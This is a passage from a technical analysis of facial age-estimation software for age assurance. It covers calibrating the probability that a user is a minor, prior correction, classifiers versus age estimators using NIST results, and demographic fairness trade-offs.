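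The training prior does no harm here, because the second step captures its effect on the estimates. On the site from the worked example, where one visitor in ten is a minor, an estimate of 22 from the network with an average training age of 30 gives an 11% probability of being under 18. An estimate of 20 from the network without a pull gives the same probability. An operator who applied that network's figures to the estimate of 22 would get 2.4%.

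The tester doesn't have to match the service's age mix and can recruit equal numbers at every age. But one error curve may not suit every age. *Mixed cumulative probit* compared models for six measurements of bones and teeth in 1,296 people from birth to 22. For five of the six, a model whose spread changes with age predicted new data better than one with a constant spread. Facial growth may well behave similarly, so the tester should measure the spread at 14 and at 20 instead of assuming it is the same.

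The measured likelihoods apply to only one version of the software. Based on the rates Biometric Update lists, yoti-004 gives 12.7% of 20-year-olds an estimate between 25 and 28, compared with 8.9% for regula-000. A developer who retrains the network has to measure the likelihoods again.

This method fails if the service's pictures differ from the test pictures or if its age prior is wrong. It also fails at very high age estimates, where even a large test may include no 17-year-olds.

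### Fitting the probability on a service's own users

In the second method, the operator takes a random sample of users, finds their ages from documents, and fits a curve for the share of minors at each estimated age. The sample already reflects the service's age mix, so the operator doesn't need a separate likelihood and prior.

Logistic regression fits a curve of the form

log(odds of being a minor) = α + β*â*

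It needs only two numbers, α and β, so a modest sample can be enough. However, the logarithm of the odds may not change linearly with the estimate. In the worked example, a line through the correct values at estimates of 16 and 20 would give a 0.5% probability of being a minor at an estimate of 25, about six times the correct 0.08%.

Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the curve except that the probability of being a minor does not rise as the estimate rises. Suppose the sample contains equal numbers of people with estimates of 19, 20 and 21, and the shares of minors are 20%, 8% and 12%. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both estimates a probability of 10%. This flexibility requires more data. In a sample of 1,000 people from the worked example's site, only about 28 would have an estimate of 20. If three of them were minors, the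 true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 28%. At high estimates where the sample contains no minors, isotonic regression gives a probability of exactly zero, even though some minors could still receive those estimates.

Both kinds of curve go out of date when the age mix of the users changes. If the share of minors on the example site rises from 10% to 40%, an estimate of 20 should correspond to a 42.5% probability of being a minor, but the old curve will still give 11%.

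The choice of people to label also matters. Many services ask for documents only from people whose estimated age is below the challenge age, so they have no labels for anyone estimated to be above it. A curve fitted to such data is unreliable for the people who pass, who are the ones a regulator worries about.

The age labels can be wrong, as are some of the declared dates of birth in India's Aadhaar system. Athar and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how each date of birth was established, and checking whether each resident's records agree over time.

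An operator can combine the two methods by taking the likelihoods from published tests and checking the resulting probabilities against a small random sample of its own users. The sample would be too small to fit an isotonic curve, but it could show that twice as many minors are getting a certain estimate as the calculation predicts.

### Replacing the training prior

If the software returns a probability for every age, and the developer discloses the ages in the training collection, there is a shortcut. The operator can divide out the training prior and multiply by the site's own:

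P_new(*a* given *x*) ∝ P_train(*a* given *x*) × P_new(*a*)/P_train(*a*)

The symbol ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to sum to one. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, because P_train(*a* given *x*) is proportional to P(*x* given *a*) × P_train(*a*), and dividing by P_train(*a*) leaves only the likelihood. Statisticians call it a prior shift when only the prior differs.

With only two classes, the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose the software gives a 30% probability that a visitor is a minor, half of the people in its training collection were minors, and 5% of the site's visitors are:

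- minor: 30% × 5%/50% = 3%
- adult: 70% × 95%/50% = 133%
- corrected probability of being a minor: 3/(3 + 133) = 2.2%

Applying the 30% directly would overstate the risk almost fourteenfold. The output of a yes-or-no classifier for a single legal age also depends on the share of underage people in its training data.

The two-class version is exact only if the ages within each class are distributed as they were in training. Suppose a network learned from equal numbers of people aged 16 to 21 and now serves a university site:

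| Age | Network's probability | Share in training | Share on the site | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 17 | 20% | 16.7% | 4% | 4.7% |
| 18 | 25% | 16.7% | 20% | 29.2% |
| 19 | 20% | 16.7% | 25% | 29.2% |
| 20 | 15% | 16.7% | 25% | 21.9% |
| 21 | 10% | 16.7% | 25% | 14.6% |

The probability of being a minor falls from 30% to 5.2%, and the average age rises from 18.4 to 19.1. The two-class formula would give 4.3%, because it does not account for most minors on this site being 17.

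The correction assumes that people of a given age look the same in both populations and are lit and photographed the same way. If the 17-year-olds who try to enter a site look a year older than those in the training data, the correction treats them as 18-year-olds. This could easily happen, since a 17-year-old who looks 14 has less reason to try.

*Inter-population differences in acetabular senescence* compares reference collections of skeletons used to estimate age at death from the hip socket. For Portuguese skeletons, a Portuguese collection gave smaller errors than a North American one, and collections from distant populations led to more underestimation overall. Different age mixes in the collections could explain some of this. But if hip sockets wear at different rates in the two populations, changing the prior can't correct for it, and the researcher needs new likelihoods.

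### Software that returns a probability for each age

Replacing the prior also requires that the network's probabilities were right for its training population, which depends on how the developer trained it. Suppose that of the people with a certain look, 30% are 17, 40% are 18 and 30% are 19. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) explains that cross-entropy, a common training objective, is smallest when the network returns these percentages. An objective based on the distance in years is smallest when the network puts 100% on 18, which keeps the average error small but turns a 30% probability of being a minor into zero. The paper's experiments also favour cross-entropy over objectives designed for ordered categories for measuring uncertainty.

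Ordinal regression predicts ordered categories, such as ages. *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) and *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression* (2026) both favour predicted distributions with one peak or nearly so. One peak is plausible for ages, since a face that could be 17 or 19 could presumably also be 18. But a distribution that peaks at 19 could put either 5% or 35% of its probability below 18, so an estimator with single-peaked distributions still has to be tested for calibration.

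### Measuring calibration

The most informative test is a reliability diagram. The tester groups people of known age by their predicted probability of being a minor, then plots the average prediction in each group against the share who really are minors. If the probabilities are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points above it mean that the predicted probabilities are too low.

When software returns a probability for each age, the tester has to choose a cut-off before checking calibration, and a good result at 18 doesn't guarantee one at 16. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) includes code that draws a separate curve for each cut-off between ordered categories. For a legal age of 18, the tester adds up the predicted probabilities for all ages below 18 and compares the total with the share of people who are under 18.

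Two other measures each reduce the comparison to one number. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *z*)², where *p* is the predicted probability of being a minor and *z* is 1 for a minor and 0 for an adult. A lower score is better. The binned calibration error is the average absolute gap between the mean prediction and the actual share of minors in each group, weighted by group size.

Both numbers can look good when the software fails exactly where it matters. Here is an invented test of 10,000 people:

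| Group | People | Predicted share of minors | Actual share of minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look clearly adult | 9,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Look close to the limit | 600 | 10% | 30% |
| Look clearly under age | 400 | 95% | 95% |

The binned calibration error is only 1.2 percentage points, because 94% of the people are in groups with no error. The Brier score is 0.018, and correcting the middle group would lower it only to 0.015. Yet for that group, whose members are the hardest to classify, the software reports only a third of the true risk. An operator who challenged only people with a reported risk above 20% would let all 600 people in the group through, including 180 minors.

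The Brier score also depends on how well the software separates minors from adults and how many minors there are. On a site where 5% of users are minors, software that gives everyone a 5% probability of being a minor is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0475, even though it is useless for telling minors from adults.

A tester should therefore look at probabilities near the threshold at which the service changes its decision. If that threshold is 1%, a group that runs from 0% to 10% is far too wide because it mixes people at 0.01% with people at 9%. Narrower groups require more people in the test, since even a group of 1,000 with a true share of 1% would typically include anywhere from 4 to 16 minors. The result also holds only for the age mix in the test. A diagram for all users can hide opposite errors in different demographic groups.

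### The hand study's "calibrated" probability

*Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* describes a system that estimates age from the back of the hand. Bovo and colleagues collected 6,790 images from 436 people aged 10 to 67, and their best network had an MAE of 5.8 years. They calculate the probability that a person is an adult from each image's mean μ and standard deviation σ, using the bell-curve formula given earlier. They call this probability calibrated, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports.

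Bovo and colleagues did not measure calibration. They report no reliability diagram, Brier score or binned calibration error. Their training objective rewards a network for a suitable σ, but this doesn't guarantee good probabilities for new people. They don't report the network's typical σ, but infer a value of about 7.2 years from the MAE by assuming that the bell curve is correct.

With a σ that large, the shape of the curve affects the result. For a mean of 20, the formula gives a 39% probability of being under 18, but about a fifth of that probability comes from ages below 10, and no participant was that young.

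The published error rates at three cut-offs allow a rough check. From them we can work out how many people in each age band fall between one cut-off and the next, which gives four points of a reliability diagram. The counts below are averages across tests of 66 people each, 29 of them minors, so they can be fractions.

| Probability of being a minor, according to the formula | People per test | Share who are minors |
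|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | 13.6 | 0% |
| 4% to 7.7% | 5.1 | 17% |
| 7.7% to 22.5% | 12.5 | 24% |
| Over 22.5% | 34.8 | 72% |

In the second and third rows, the share of minors is higher than the formula allows. This is weak evidence, because the published rates are rounded and based on few people. They are also inconsistent at the middle cut-off, where the rates for the three age bands of minors imply that 2.9% of all minors pass, but Bovo and colleagues give 0.9% elsewhere. With 0.9%, the share in the second row would be about 6%, which fits the formula, but the share in the third row would be 28%, which fits it even less well than before.

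The networks' training might explain a shortfall. Minors made up 46% of the participants, but Bovo and colleagues gave more weight to rare ages, within limits, and most of the rare ages were probably adult ages. Weighting every age from 10 to 67 equally would cut the minors' share to 14%. The networks' implicit prior probability that a person is a minor is therefore probably between 14% and 46%, while 44% of the people in the tests were minors.

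An operator would need to know this prior more exactly. Suppose the formula gives a visitor a 30% probability of being a minor, on a site where 5% of users are minors. The two-class correction changes that probability to 2.6% if the hidden prior is 46%, but to 12% if it is 14%.

Bovo and colleagues acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption needs validation between ages 15 and 21, "where it matters most". Their own tests could not validate it there because each included only seven people aged 16 or 17 and four aged 18 or 19.

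## Classifiers trained on the legal age compared with age estimators

The hand study used a bell curve to convert an estimated age into a probability of being an adult. A developer can instead train a network, called a classifier, to predict directly from a photograph whether the person is under 18. This may seem the obvious choice, since the legal question is only whether somebody has reached the legal age.

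### What each design learns

To train a classifier, the developer labels each photograph 1 if the person is under 18 and 0 otherwise. The network returns a number *p* between 0 and 1, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is −log(*p*) for a minor and −log(1 − *p*) for an adult. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with a certain look are minors. Their average loss is

−0.3 log(*p*) − 0.7 log(1 − *p*)

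The loss is 0.76 if the network returns 10% and 0.69 if it returns 50%. As with the age distributions described earlier, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network returns the true share of 30%.

An age estimator can give the same probability as a classifier trained on the legal age if it returns a full distribution over ages. For example, if the correct distribution for a face puts 10% on age 16, 20% on age 17 and the rest on 18 and over, the probability that the person is under 18 is 30%. If both models were trained perfectly on the same photographs, they would give the same probability for every face, and that probability would reflect the mix of ages in those photographs.

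Most estimators, however, return only a single age, which isn't enough to determine the probability that the person is under the legal age. The next table gives the probabilities for two photographs, a sharp one where the age estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 years and a dim one where it is 4 years. The probabilities come from a bell curve centred on the estimate.

| Estimate | Under 18, sharp photograph | Under 18, dim photograph |
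|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 31% |
| 22 | 0.4% | 16% |
| 25 | under 0.001% | 4% |

With a challenge age of 25, the person in the dim photograph passes with an estimate of 25 and a 4% probability of being a minor. The person in the sharp photograph fails with an estimate of 22, although their probability of being a minor is ten times lower.

If the spread were the same for every photograph, a higher estimate would always mean a lower probability of being under the legal age. Any cut-off on the probability would then correspond to some challenge age, and the classifier and the estimator would pass the same people. A classifier can outperform a correctly calibrated single estimate only to the extent that faces with the same estimate differ in their probability of being under the legal age.

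### How much the spread could help

An estimator that also returns the spread σ can use a rule that takes it into account, such as passing a person if

*â* − *k*σ ≥ 18

where *k* sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose half of all photographs are sharp and half are dim, with the standard deviations above, and the adults are spread evenly from 18 to 47. Setting *k* to 2.55 lets about as many adults through as a challenge age of 25:

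| Rule | Cut-off, sharp | Cut-off, dim | Adults who pass | 17-year-olds who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of at least 25 | 25 | 25 | 75% | 1.1% |
| Estimate minus 2.55σ of at least 18 | 21.8 | 28.2 | 75% | 0.16% |

The share of 17-year-olds who pass falls to a seventh. Nearly all the 17-year-olds who passed under the single cut-off had dim photographs, so raising the cut-off for dim photographs stops most of them. Among adults, 64% of those with bad cameras now pass instead of 75%, compared with 86% of those with sharp photographs. The example assumes that the software has the exact value of σ.

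David, Novikov and colleagues (2024), in *JAM*, tested a rule of this kind on real selfies. Their network returns a mean age μ and a spread σ. They multiply σ by a factor that depends on the five-year band containing μ, then subtract the result from μ to get the lower end of an age range. A person passes if this lower end is above the legal age. They choose the factors on a separate set of photographs to reach a target error rate.

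They compared this rule with a plain challenge age of 25, after adjusting it to pass the same share of adults, 81.4%. The false positive rate (FPR) was 0.7% with the single estimate and 0.1% with the range. (One sentence in the paper describes the FPR as the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors. That can't be what they measured, because a challenge age of 25 flags far more than 0.7% of adults.)

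The factors are needed because the network's σ is not a standard deviation. Without the weights that David and colleagues attach to different ages, their training loss for one photograph is

|μ − *a*| + σ + 1.5 × ((μ − *a*)/(σ + *c*))²

where *c* is a constant. For a group of photographs whose errors have a standard deviation *s*, this loss is lowest when σ + *c* is proportional to *s* to the power of two-thirds. Doubling the spread of the errors then raises σ + *c* by only 59%. So σ puts photographs in the right order, from easy to hard, but understates how much harder the hard ones are. A factor for each age band corrects the average within the band and leaves this compression in place. A loss based on the bell curve's own formula might therefore give a somewhat better rule.

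The sevenfold improvement is uncertain. Both rates are rounded, so the true ratio in the test could be between about 4 and 15. David and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how many of the 113,000 selfies show minors. If there were 5,000, a rate of 0.1% would mean five errors. The selfies came from the developer's customers, aged 3 to 91, and the team deliberately made the collection harder to classify than normal traffic. The FPR may include small children, who are easy to recognise as minors, so the rate for 17-year-olds is probably higher.

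A second test used a legal age of 21 and a challenge age of 28. The FPR was 0.8% with the single estimate and zero with the range, and 75.7% of adults passed under both rules. This test adds little evidence because the pictures were synthetic portraits with assigned ages, none of them under 18, and the network's mean absolute error (MAE) on them was 11.2 years.

Even so, the result on real selfies is good evidence that σ contains useful information. If the share of minors falls steadily as μ rises, no rule based on μ alone can beat a simple cut-off at the same pass rate for adults, so an improvement this large must come from σ or from chance. The result supports using more of an estimator's output, but it is not direct evidence about classifiers.

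### The case for a classifier

A classifier's training concentrates on the people who are hard to classify. Once the network gives a 60-year-old a 0.01% probability of being a minor, their photograph adds only 0.0001 to the loss, while an 18-year-old with a probability of 50% adds 0.69. When an age estimator is trained, the 60-year-old still adds to the loss, because a guess of 66 is an error of six years. Many algorithms also make larger errors at older ages. On immigration-office photographs, Hanaoka and colleagues report that neurotechnology-000 has an MAE for women of 3.8 years at ages 18 to 30 and 9.0 years at ages 51 to 80. Much of an estimator's training may therefore go into telling 60 from 66, which doesn't help decide whether someone is under 18.

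A developer can give an estimator the same focus by weighting the loss. In JAM, an error of a given size counts about three times as much at 17 as at 60 in the first term of the loss and, for a given σ, about ten times as much in the last term. This reduces the classifier's advantage, though a weight that changes gradually with age doesn't single out the legal age as sharply as a classifier does.

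The classifier also returns a probability without assuming that ages follow a bell curve. If most people with a certain look are 25 but a few are 16, it can learn the share of minors directly. The operator still has to check that the probabilities are calibrated and correct them for the site's base rate of minors.

A smaller advantage of classifiers is that the label "under 18" stays correct when people round their ages down. *Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API) Version 1.0* (Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother, 2023) points out that people do this, so someone of 18 years and 11 months says 18. An estimator trained on such ages may guess about half a year too low.

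### The case for an estimator

A classifier for 18 can't be used for a limit of 16 or 21, so a service with several limits needs several classifiers. Their outputs may contradict each other, for example by giving the same visitor a 30% probability of being under 16 and a 20% probability of being under 18. This can't happen when both probabilities come from one full age distribution.

A single age estimate can be used for several age limits if testers have measured its errors. Hanaoka and colleagues list the challenge age that each algorithm needs to keep the FPR below 1% for people of a given age. The table shows their results on the immigration-office photographs for the oldest minors under each of three limits.

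| Algorithm | Limit of 16 (15-year-olds) | Limit of 18 (17-year-olds) | Limit of 21 (20-year-olds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| regula-000 | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| idemia-002 | 23 | 26 | 31 |
| roc-001 | 26 | 28 | 33 |
| yoti-003 | 27 | 30 | 33 |

With an age estimator, an operator can move to a new limit by changing one number, without asking the developer for new software. The operator can also make the check stricter by raising the challenge age. On Yoti's own selfies, according to Biometric Update, raising it from 21 to 25 cuts the share of 14- to 17-year-olds who pass from 1.10% to 0.04%.

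An operator can also adjust a classifier's cut-off, for example by requiring the probability that a person is under the legal age to be below 1% instead of 5%. Testers who know the participants' ages can also measure its errors at each year of age. The main advantage of a challenge age is that it is easier to explain and to compare between developers. "Estimated at 25 or over" means much the same for every estimator, but one developer's 1% may correspond to another's 5%, depending on the share of minors in each training collection.

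The more serious objection to classifiers is that their training labels omit how far each person is from the legal age. If that age is 18, a boy of 12 and one of 17 years and 11 months get the same label, while a boy of 18 years and 1 month gets the opposite one, although the two older boys look almost identical. The classifier should give each of those two a probability of about 50% of being under 18. A large network may instead memorise the labels of its training photographs and become overconfident about new photographs.

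In *Are you eligible?*, Singh, Nagpal and colleagues (2018) trained an early classifier to separate adults from minors. Its network describes each face by a list of numbers, and training penalises descriptions that are far from the average of their class. This pushes 12-year-olds and 17-year-olds towards the same description, because both are in the class of minors. The researchers found no existing collection of faces of people under 18, so they assembled one with 307 minors among its 317 people. They reported higher accuracy than a commercial system, but the share of faces classified correctly doesn't show how often 17-year-olds pass under a strict cut-off.

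A simple model shows how much the label can discard. Suppose the ages of people with a certain look follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 2.5 years, and the network has to learn where the curve is centred. For each photograph, the label contains only a fraction of the information that the exact age would give about the centre:

φ(*z*)² / (Φ(*z*) × (1 − Φ(*z*)))

Here *z* is the distance from 18 to the centre in standard deviations, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the share of the area under that curve below *z*. The fraction is 64% for people who look 18, 13% for those who look 23 and 2.5% for those who look 25. Almost everyone who looks 25 is an adult, so nearly all their labels are the same, and a classifier would need about 40 times as many photographs of them as an age estimator to place the curve as precisely.

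This calculation favours the estimator by assuming the bell curve. Under that assumption, the share of minors among people who look 25 can be inferred from the ages of the others with that look, most of them adults. NIST's results for cvut-003, which passes several times as many 17-year-olds as a bell curve predicts, show that this inference can be badly wrong. An estimator is probably still the safer choice when there are only a few thousand training photographs, because they would include too few minors who look 25 to train a classifier well. A classifier might learn the true share from tens of millions. An operator who uses an estimator can avoid relying on the bell curve by measuring how many 17-year-olds pass.

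### NIST's comparison

NIST's 2023 rules required every submission to include an estimation function, which returns an age, and a verification function, which receives a photograph and an age threshold and returns yes or no. Developers could put a dedicated classifier in the verification function. Hanaoka and colleagues compared how often the two functions let 14- to 17-year-olds through at a threshold of 25.

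The original edition of the report, NIST (2024), covers six algorithms: dermalog-001, incode-000, neurotechnology-000, roc-000, unissey-001 and yoti-001. It concludes that there is no evidence "(yet)" that a classifier can outperform an estimator on this task. But five of the six developers had not submitted a separate classifier. Their verification function called the estimator and checked whether the result was at least 25, so the two functions had to agree.

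The sixth, from Unissey, had an FPR of 10.7% in estimation but 6.1% in verification for males in the immigration-office photographs. The rates differed because Unissey's verification function tested whether the estimate was *above* 25, and its estimates are whole numbers, so the real threshold was 26. The first edition therefore contained no known example of a classifier.

By August 2025 the comparison covered 24 algorithms, and NIST had not changed the conclusion. For 21 of them, the FPRs from the two functions differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The table shows the three exceptions and three typical cases, again for the immigration-office photographs.

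| Algorithm | Estimate of at least 25 (males, females) | Verification function (males, females) |
|---|---|---|
| idemia-001 | 0.4%, 1.2% | 0.4%, 1.2% |
| yoti-001 | 1.2%, 9.0% | 1.2%, 8.9% |
| jumio-000 | 2.1%, 8.8% | 2.1%, 8.8% |
| unissey-001 | 10.7%, 12.7% | 6.1%, 7.4% |
| viante-000 | 13.8%, 25.3% | 8.3%, 16.3% |
| hzailu-001 | 34.1%, 36.1% | 25.9%, 28.2% |

Hanaoka and colleagues don't explain the gaps for viante-000 and hzailu-001. Both could be real classifiers, but a threshold of 26 would also fit the gaps. Other tables in the same report show that viante-000 passes about 37% of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25 and fewer than 10% at 28, so the rate falls by an average of at least 35% with each added year of challenge age. Its verification function lowers the FPR by 36% to 40%. For hzailu-001, the pass rate falls by about a quarter per year, and the verification function lowers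 the FPR by 22% to 24%. The match is only approximate, because the tables cover somewhat different groups of people.

NIST's comparison gives no false negative rate (FNR), so even a genuine classifier with a lower FPR might have been stricter rather than better. Unissey's function cut the FPR by more than two-fifths just by sending more people to a document check.

JAM is probably Jumio's model, because the placings in NIST's test that David and colleagues report broadly fit jumio-000. If so, NIST has not tested the sevenfold improvement, and the verification function didn't use the range rule, since its results match the plain estimate. The FPR of jumio-000 on the border photographs was 22.9% for males and 42.9% for females, compared with 0.7% on the developer's own selfies. NIST's figures cover only ages 14 to 17, which explains part of the difference, and its border photographs are of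 lower quality.

### Whether the rules favoured either design

The 2023 rules made it hard to submit a good classifier. A verification function had to accept any threshold, even a fractional one such as 2.5 years. The rules listed 12, 13, 16, 18, 21 and 70 as the expected thresholds, but NIST might use others. A developer who had trained one classifier for each listed age would have had none for 25, the threshold in the published comparison. It was easier to call the age estimator, which could handle any threshold.

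Deciding whether someone is over 25 is also the wrong task for a classifier, because the aim is still to keep out people under 18. A classifier trained on the age of 18 would do this with a strict cut-off on its probability that a person is a minor. In NIST's test, the function had to decide whether the person was 25 or older, so training it to recognise minors would not have helped directly.

The rules gave classifiers an advantage in one respect. A developer could get a low FPR by choosing a strict internal cut-off, and the comparison would not have shown how many adults failed.

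*Age Estimation And Verification (AEV) Application Programming Interface (API) Version 2.0*, by Hanaoka, Ngan and Grother (2025), has since made the verification function optional, and NIST will now call it only with thresholds of 13, 16, 18, 21 and 25. The function now returns a score that is higher for people more likely to be above the threshold. The August 2025 comparison leaves out nine of the report's 33 algorithms, including regula-000 and idemia-002, probably because their developers no longer had to supply the function. Biometric Update's analysis of the November 2026 results still calculates the FPR from age estimates.

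To compare the new score fairly with an age estimate, a tester could call the function with a threshold of 18, find the score cutoff that passes the same share of adults as an estimated-age cutoff of 25, and compare how many 17-year-olds pass each cutoff. The score need not be a probability, so the tester would have to check its calibration separately.

A comparison between companies would still not separate the effect of the design from that of the training photographs. A developer could separate them by training the same network on the same photographs three times: as a classifier for 18, as an estimator that outputs a single age, and as an estimator that outputs a full age distribution. If the classifier beat the single-age estimator but not the full-distribution one, an operator could use the full distribution to screen out 17-year-olds at least as well as the classifier does, and could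 still change the legal age being checked.

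## Calibration within demographic groups

An age estimator's probabilities can be right for a site's users as a whole and wrong for every group among them. Take the site from the earlier worked example, where one visitor in ten is a minor, and split its visitors into two equal groups with the same ages. People in the first group look a year younger than they are, on average, and people in the second look a year older. An operator who measured the software's errors on both groups together would get the probabilities in the last column:

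| Estimate | Under 18, younger-looking group | Under 18, older-looking group | Under 18, all visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11% | 32% | 21% |
| 21 | 2.4% | 11% | 6.6% |
| 24 | 0.08% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Of all visitors with an estimate of 21, 6.6% are minors, so a reliability diagram for the whole site would show nothing wrong. But in the older-looking group, the probability at that estimate is 11%, because minors in this group more often reach 21. The ratio between the groups' probabilities grows from 3 at an estimate of 19 to 11 at an estimate of 24, so the disparity is largest among the high estimates that let people through.

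### NIST's results by sex and region of birth

In some cases, real estimators differ between groups by much more than this. The table shows the share of 17-year-olds in each group whose estimated age was 25 or more. Hanaoka and colleagues published these results, which are for the immigration-office photographs, in August 2025.

| Sex and region of birth | regula-000 | roc-001 | yoti-003 | neurotechnology-000 |
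|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, East Africa | 7% ± 2 | 14% ± 3 | 11% ± 3 | 39% ± 5 |
| Women, West Africa | 9% ± 3 | 18% ± 4 | 14% ± 4 | 64% ± 5 |
| Women, East Asia | 1.3% ± 0.5 | 10% ± 1 | 12% ± 2 | 24% ± 2 |
| Women, South Asia | 3% ± 1 | 7% ± 1 | 12% ± 2 | 13% ± 2 |
| Women, Southeast Asia | 2% ± 1 | 10% ± 3 | 14% ± 3 | 21% ± 4 |
| Women, Eastern Europe | 2% ± 1 | 0.3% ± 0.3 | 5% ± 2 | 12% ± 3 |
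| Men, East Africa | 0.3% ± 0.3 | 5% ± 2 | 1.2% ± 0.9 | 76% ± 4 |
| Men, West Africa | 3% ± 2 | 8% ± 3 | 4% ± 2 | 84% ± 4 |
| Men, East Asia | 0.2% ± 0.2 | 4.2% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 | 36% ± 2 |
| Men, South Asia | 0.7% ± 0.5 | 1.9% ± 0.8 | 1.6% ± 0.7 | 20% ± 2 |
| Men, Southeast Asia | 1.1% ± 0.8 | 3% ± 2 | 3% ± 2 | 28% ± 4 |
| Men, Eastern Europe | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 0.3% ± 0.3 | 0.6% ± 0.6 | 6% ± 2 |

The 2.4% reported earlier for regula-000 is the average over these twelve groups, but few of them have a rate close to it. With yoti-003, sex matters more than region, and East Asian women pass six times as often as East Asian men. With neurotechnology-000, African men pass more often than African women. Some algorithms don't follow the pattern at all. For example, dermalog-002 passes 31% of East European women and 11% of East African women.

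Hanaoka and colleagues expect the differences between groups to vary by algorithm, because each developer trains on its own collection of photographs and software tends to do worse on groups that appear in few of them. An operator therefore can't apply one product's correction for West African women to another product.

The groups are small, ranging from 316 photographs of West African men to 1,563 of East Asian men. NIST resampled the photographs at random 1,000 times and set the margins to cover 95% of the resulting rates. The margin for regula-000 on East European men is zero because none of them passed. The published rates for this group rise in steps of just under 0.3 percentage points, which implies around 360 photographs, so the true rate for regula-000 could be as high as 0.8%. That would still be far below the 7% for East African women, but the difference between East and West African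 women is within the margins.

NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because the immigration records contain a country of birth. Hanaoka and colleagues grouped 34 countries into six regions. The police mugshots have race labels, but NIST considers these unreliable. NIST also doesn't try to estimate skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because software may also react to features such as cheekbones, eyebrows and jaw shape.

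Birthplace is a rough substitute for ancestry. A person born in East Africa to Indian parents would count as East African, and someone born in London to Nigerian parents would appear in none of the six groups. The regions also leave out the Middle East.

The algorithms that NIST added in May 2026 had smaller demographic differences, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Cognitec reduced its mean absolute error (MAE) for East African women, and Innovatrics brought its MAE for East African men and women below 3.5 years. These figures are averages, so they don't show how many 17-year-olds pass. The November results described earlier also still include a large gap between the sexes for Shufti's software.

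### Equal errors and equal meaning

People who call an estimator biased may be referring to its MAE, its false positive rate (FPR) or its calibration, and an estimator can be fair by one of these measures and unfair by the others.

The two invented groups have the same MAE, 2.2 years, because MAE ignores the direction of errors. But equal MAE does not ensure similar pass rates. With a challenge age of 25, 0.26% of the older-looking 17-year-olds pass, compared with 0.016% of the younger-looking ones.

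Equal FPR means that a minor has the same chance of getting through whichever group they belong to. A regulator concerned with protecting all children equally would probably ask for this. NIST summarises how far software departs from it with the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for inequality of income. In NIST's version it is the average gap between two groups, divided by twice the average rate:

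*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*M*(*M* − 1)μ)

where *x*ᵢ is the rate for group *i*, *M* is the number of groups and μ is their average rate. Zero means perfect equality. For 17-year-old men from the six regions, hzailu-001 has a coefficient of 0.15 and regula-000 one of 0.66, which makes hzailu-001 look much fairer. It passes between 34% and 68% of the men in every group, while regula-000 passes between 0% and 3%. No group of children would be safer with the more equal software.

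Calibration within groups means that in each demographic group, for example, one in ten of the people given a 10% probability of being a minor is actually a minor. Someone deciding about a particular person needs this because otherwise the same probability would mean different things depending on the person's group.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

If the groups also differ in their share of minors, no imperfect estimator can satisfy every reasonable fairness criterion. Two proofs of this came out of a dispute over software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and both apply to age estimation.

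Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan gave one in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They asked for calibration within groups and also for two kinds of balance. Minors should get the same average probability in both groups, and so should adults. Call these averages *x* for minors and *y* for adults. In a group with base rate π, calibration makes the average probability over everyone equal to the share of minors:

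π*x* + (1 − π)*y* = π, which rearranges to *y* = π(1 − *x* + *y*)

Both groups must satisfy this with the same *x* and *y*. If their base rates differ, they can do so only when 1 − *x* + *y* is zero, which makes *y* zero and *x* one. The software would then have to give every minor 100% and every adult 0%. Unless the software is perfect or the base rates are equal, at least one of the three demands fails. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

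Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) covers yes-or-no decisions. In the terms used here, let *r* be the share of minors among those who pass. The earlier formula for this share can be written in odds:

*r*/(1 − *r*) = π/(1 − π) × FPR/(1 − FNR)

where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of adults who have to prove their age. If two groups have the same FPR and FNR but different base rates, *r* must differ, so passing the check is stronger evidence of adulthood in one group than in the other. With 10% minors in one group and 40% in the other, the prior odds differ by a factor of six, and so do the odds that a person who passes is a minor.

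The same conflict arises when an operator challenges everyone who has at least a 5% probability of being a minor. The software makes identical errors in both groups, and the probabilities are correct in both.

| | Group with 10% minors | Group with 40% minors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate needed to pass | 21.1 | 23.0 |
| Minors who pass | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Adults who must prove their age | 12% | 18% |

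A 22-year-old who looks 22 passes in one group but has to show an identity document in the other, only because the second group includes more children. That adult can reasonably complain. If the operator used one challenge age for both groups, the error rates would be equal, but the odds that a visitor admitted with a given estimate is a minor would be six times as high in the second group.

The theorems don't show that the bias in NIST's results was unavoidable, because NIST compared people of the same age and the base rate therefore plays no part in the gap between 7% and 0%. The two invented groups also have equal base rates, yet the software fails on both calibration and FPR. Correcting each group's estimates by a year would fix both. The conflict that the theorems describe arises only after the software stops giving some children higher age estimates than others of the same age, and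 resolving it means choosing whom to inconvenience.

### Measuring the errors of each group

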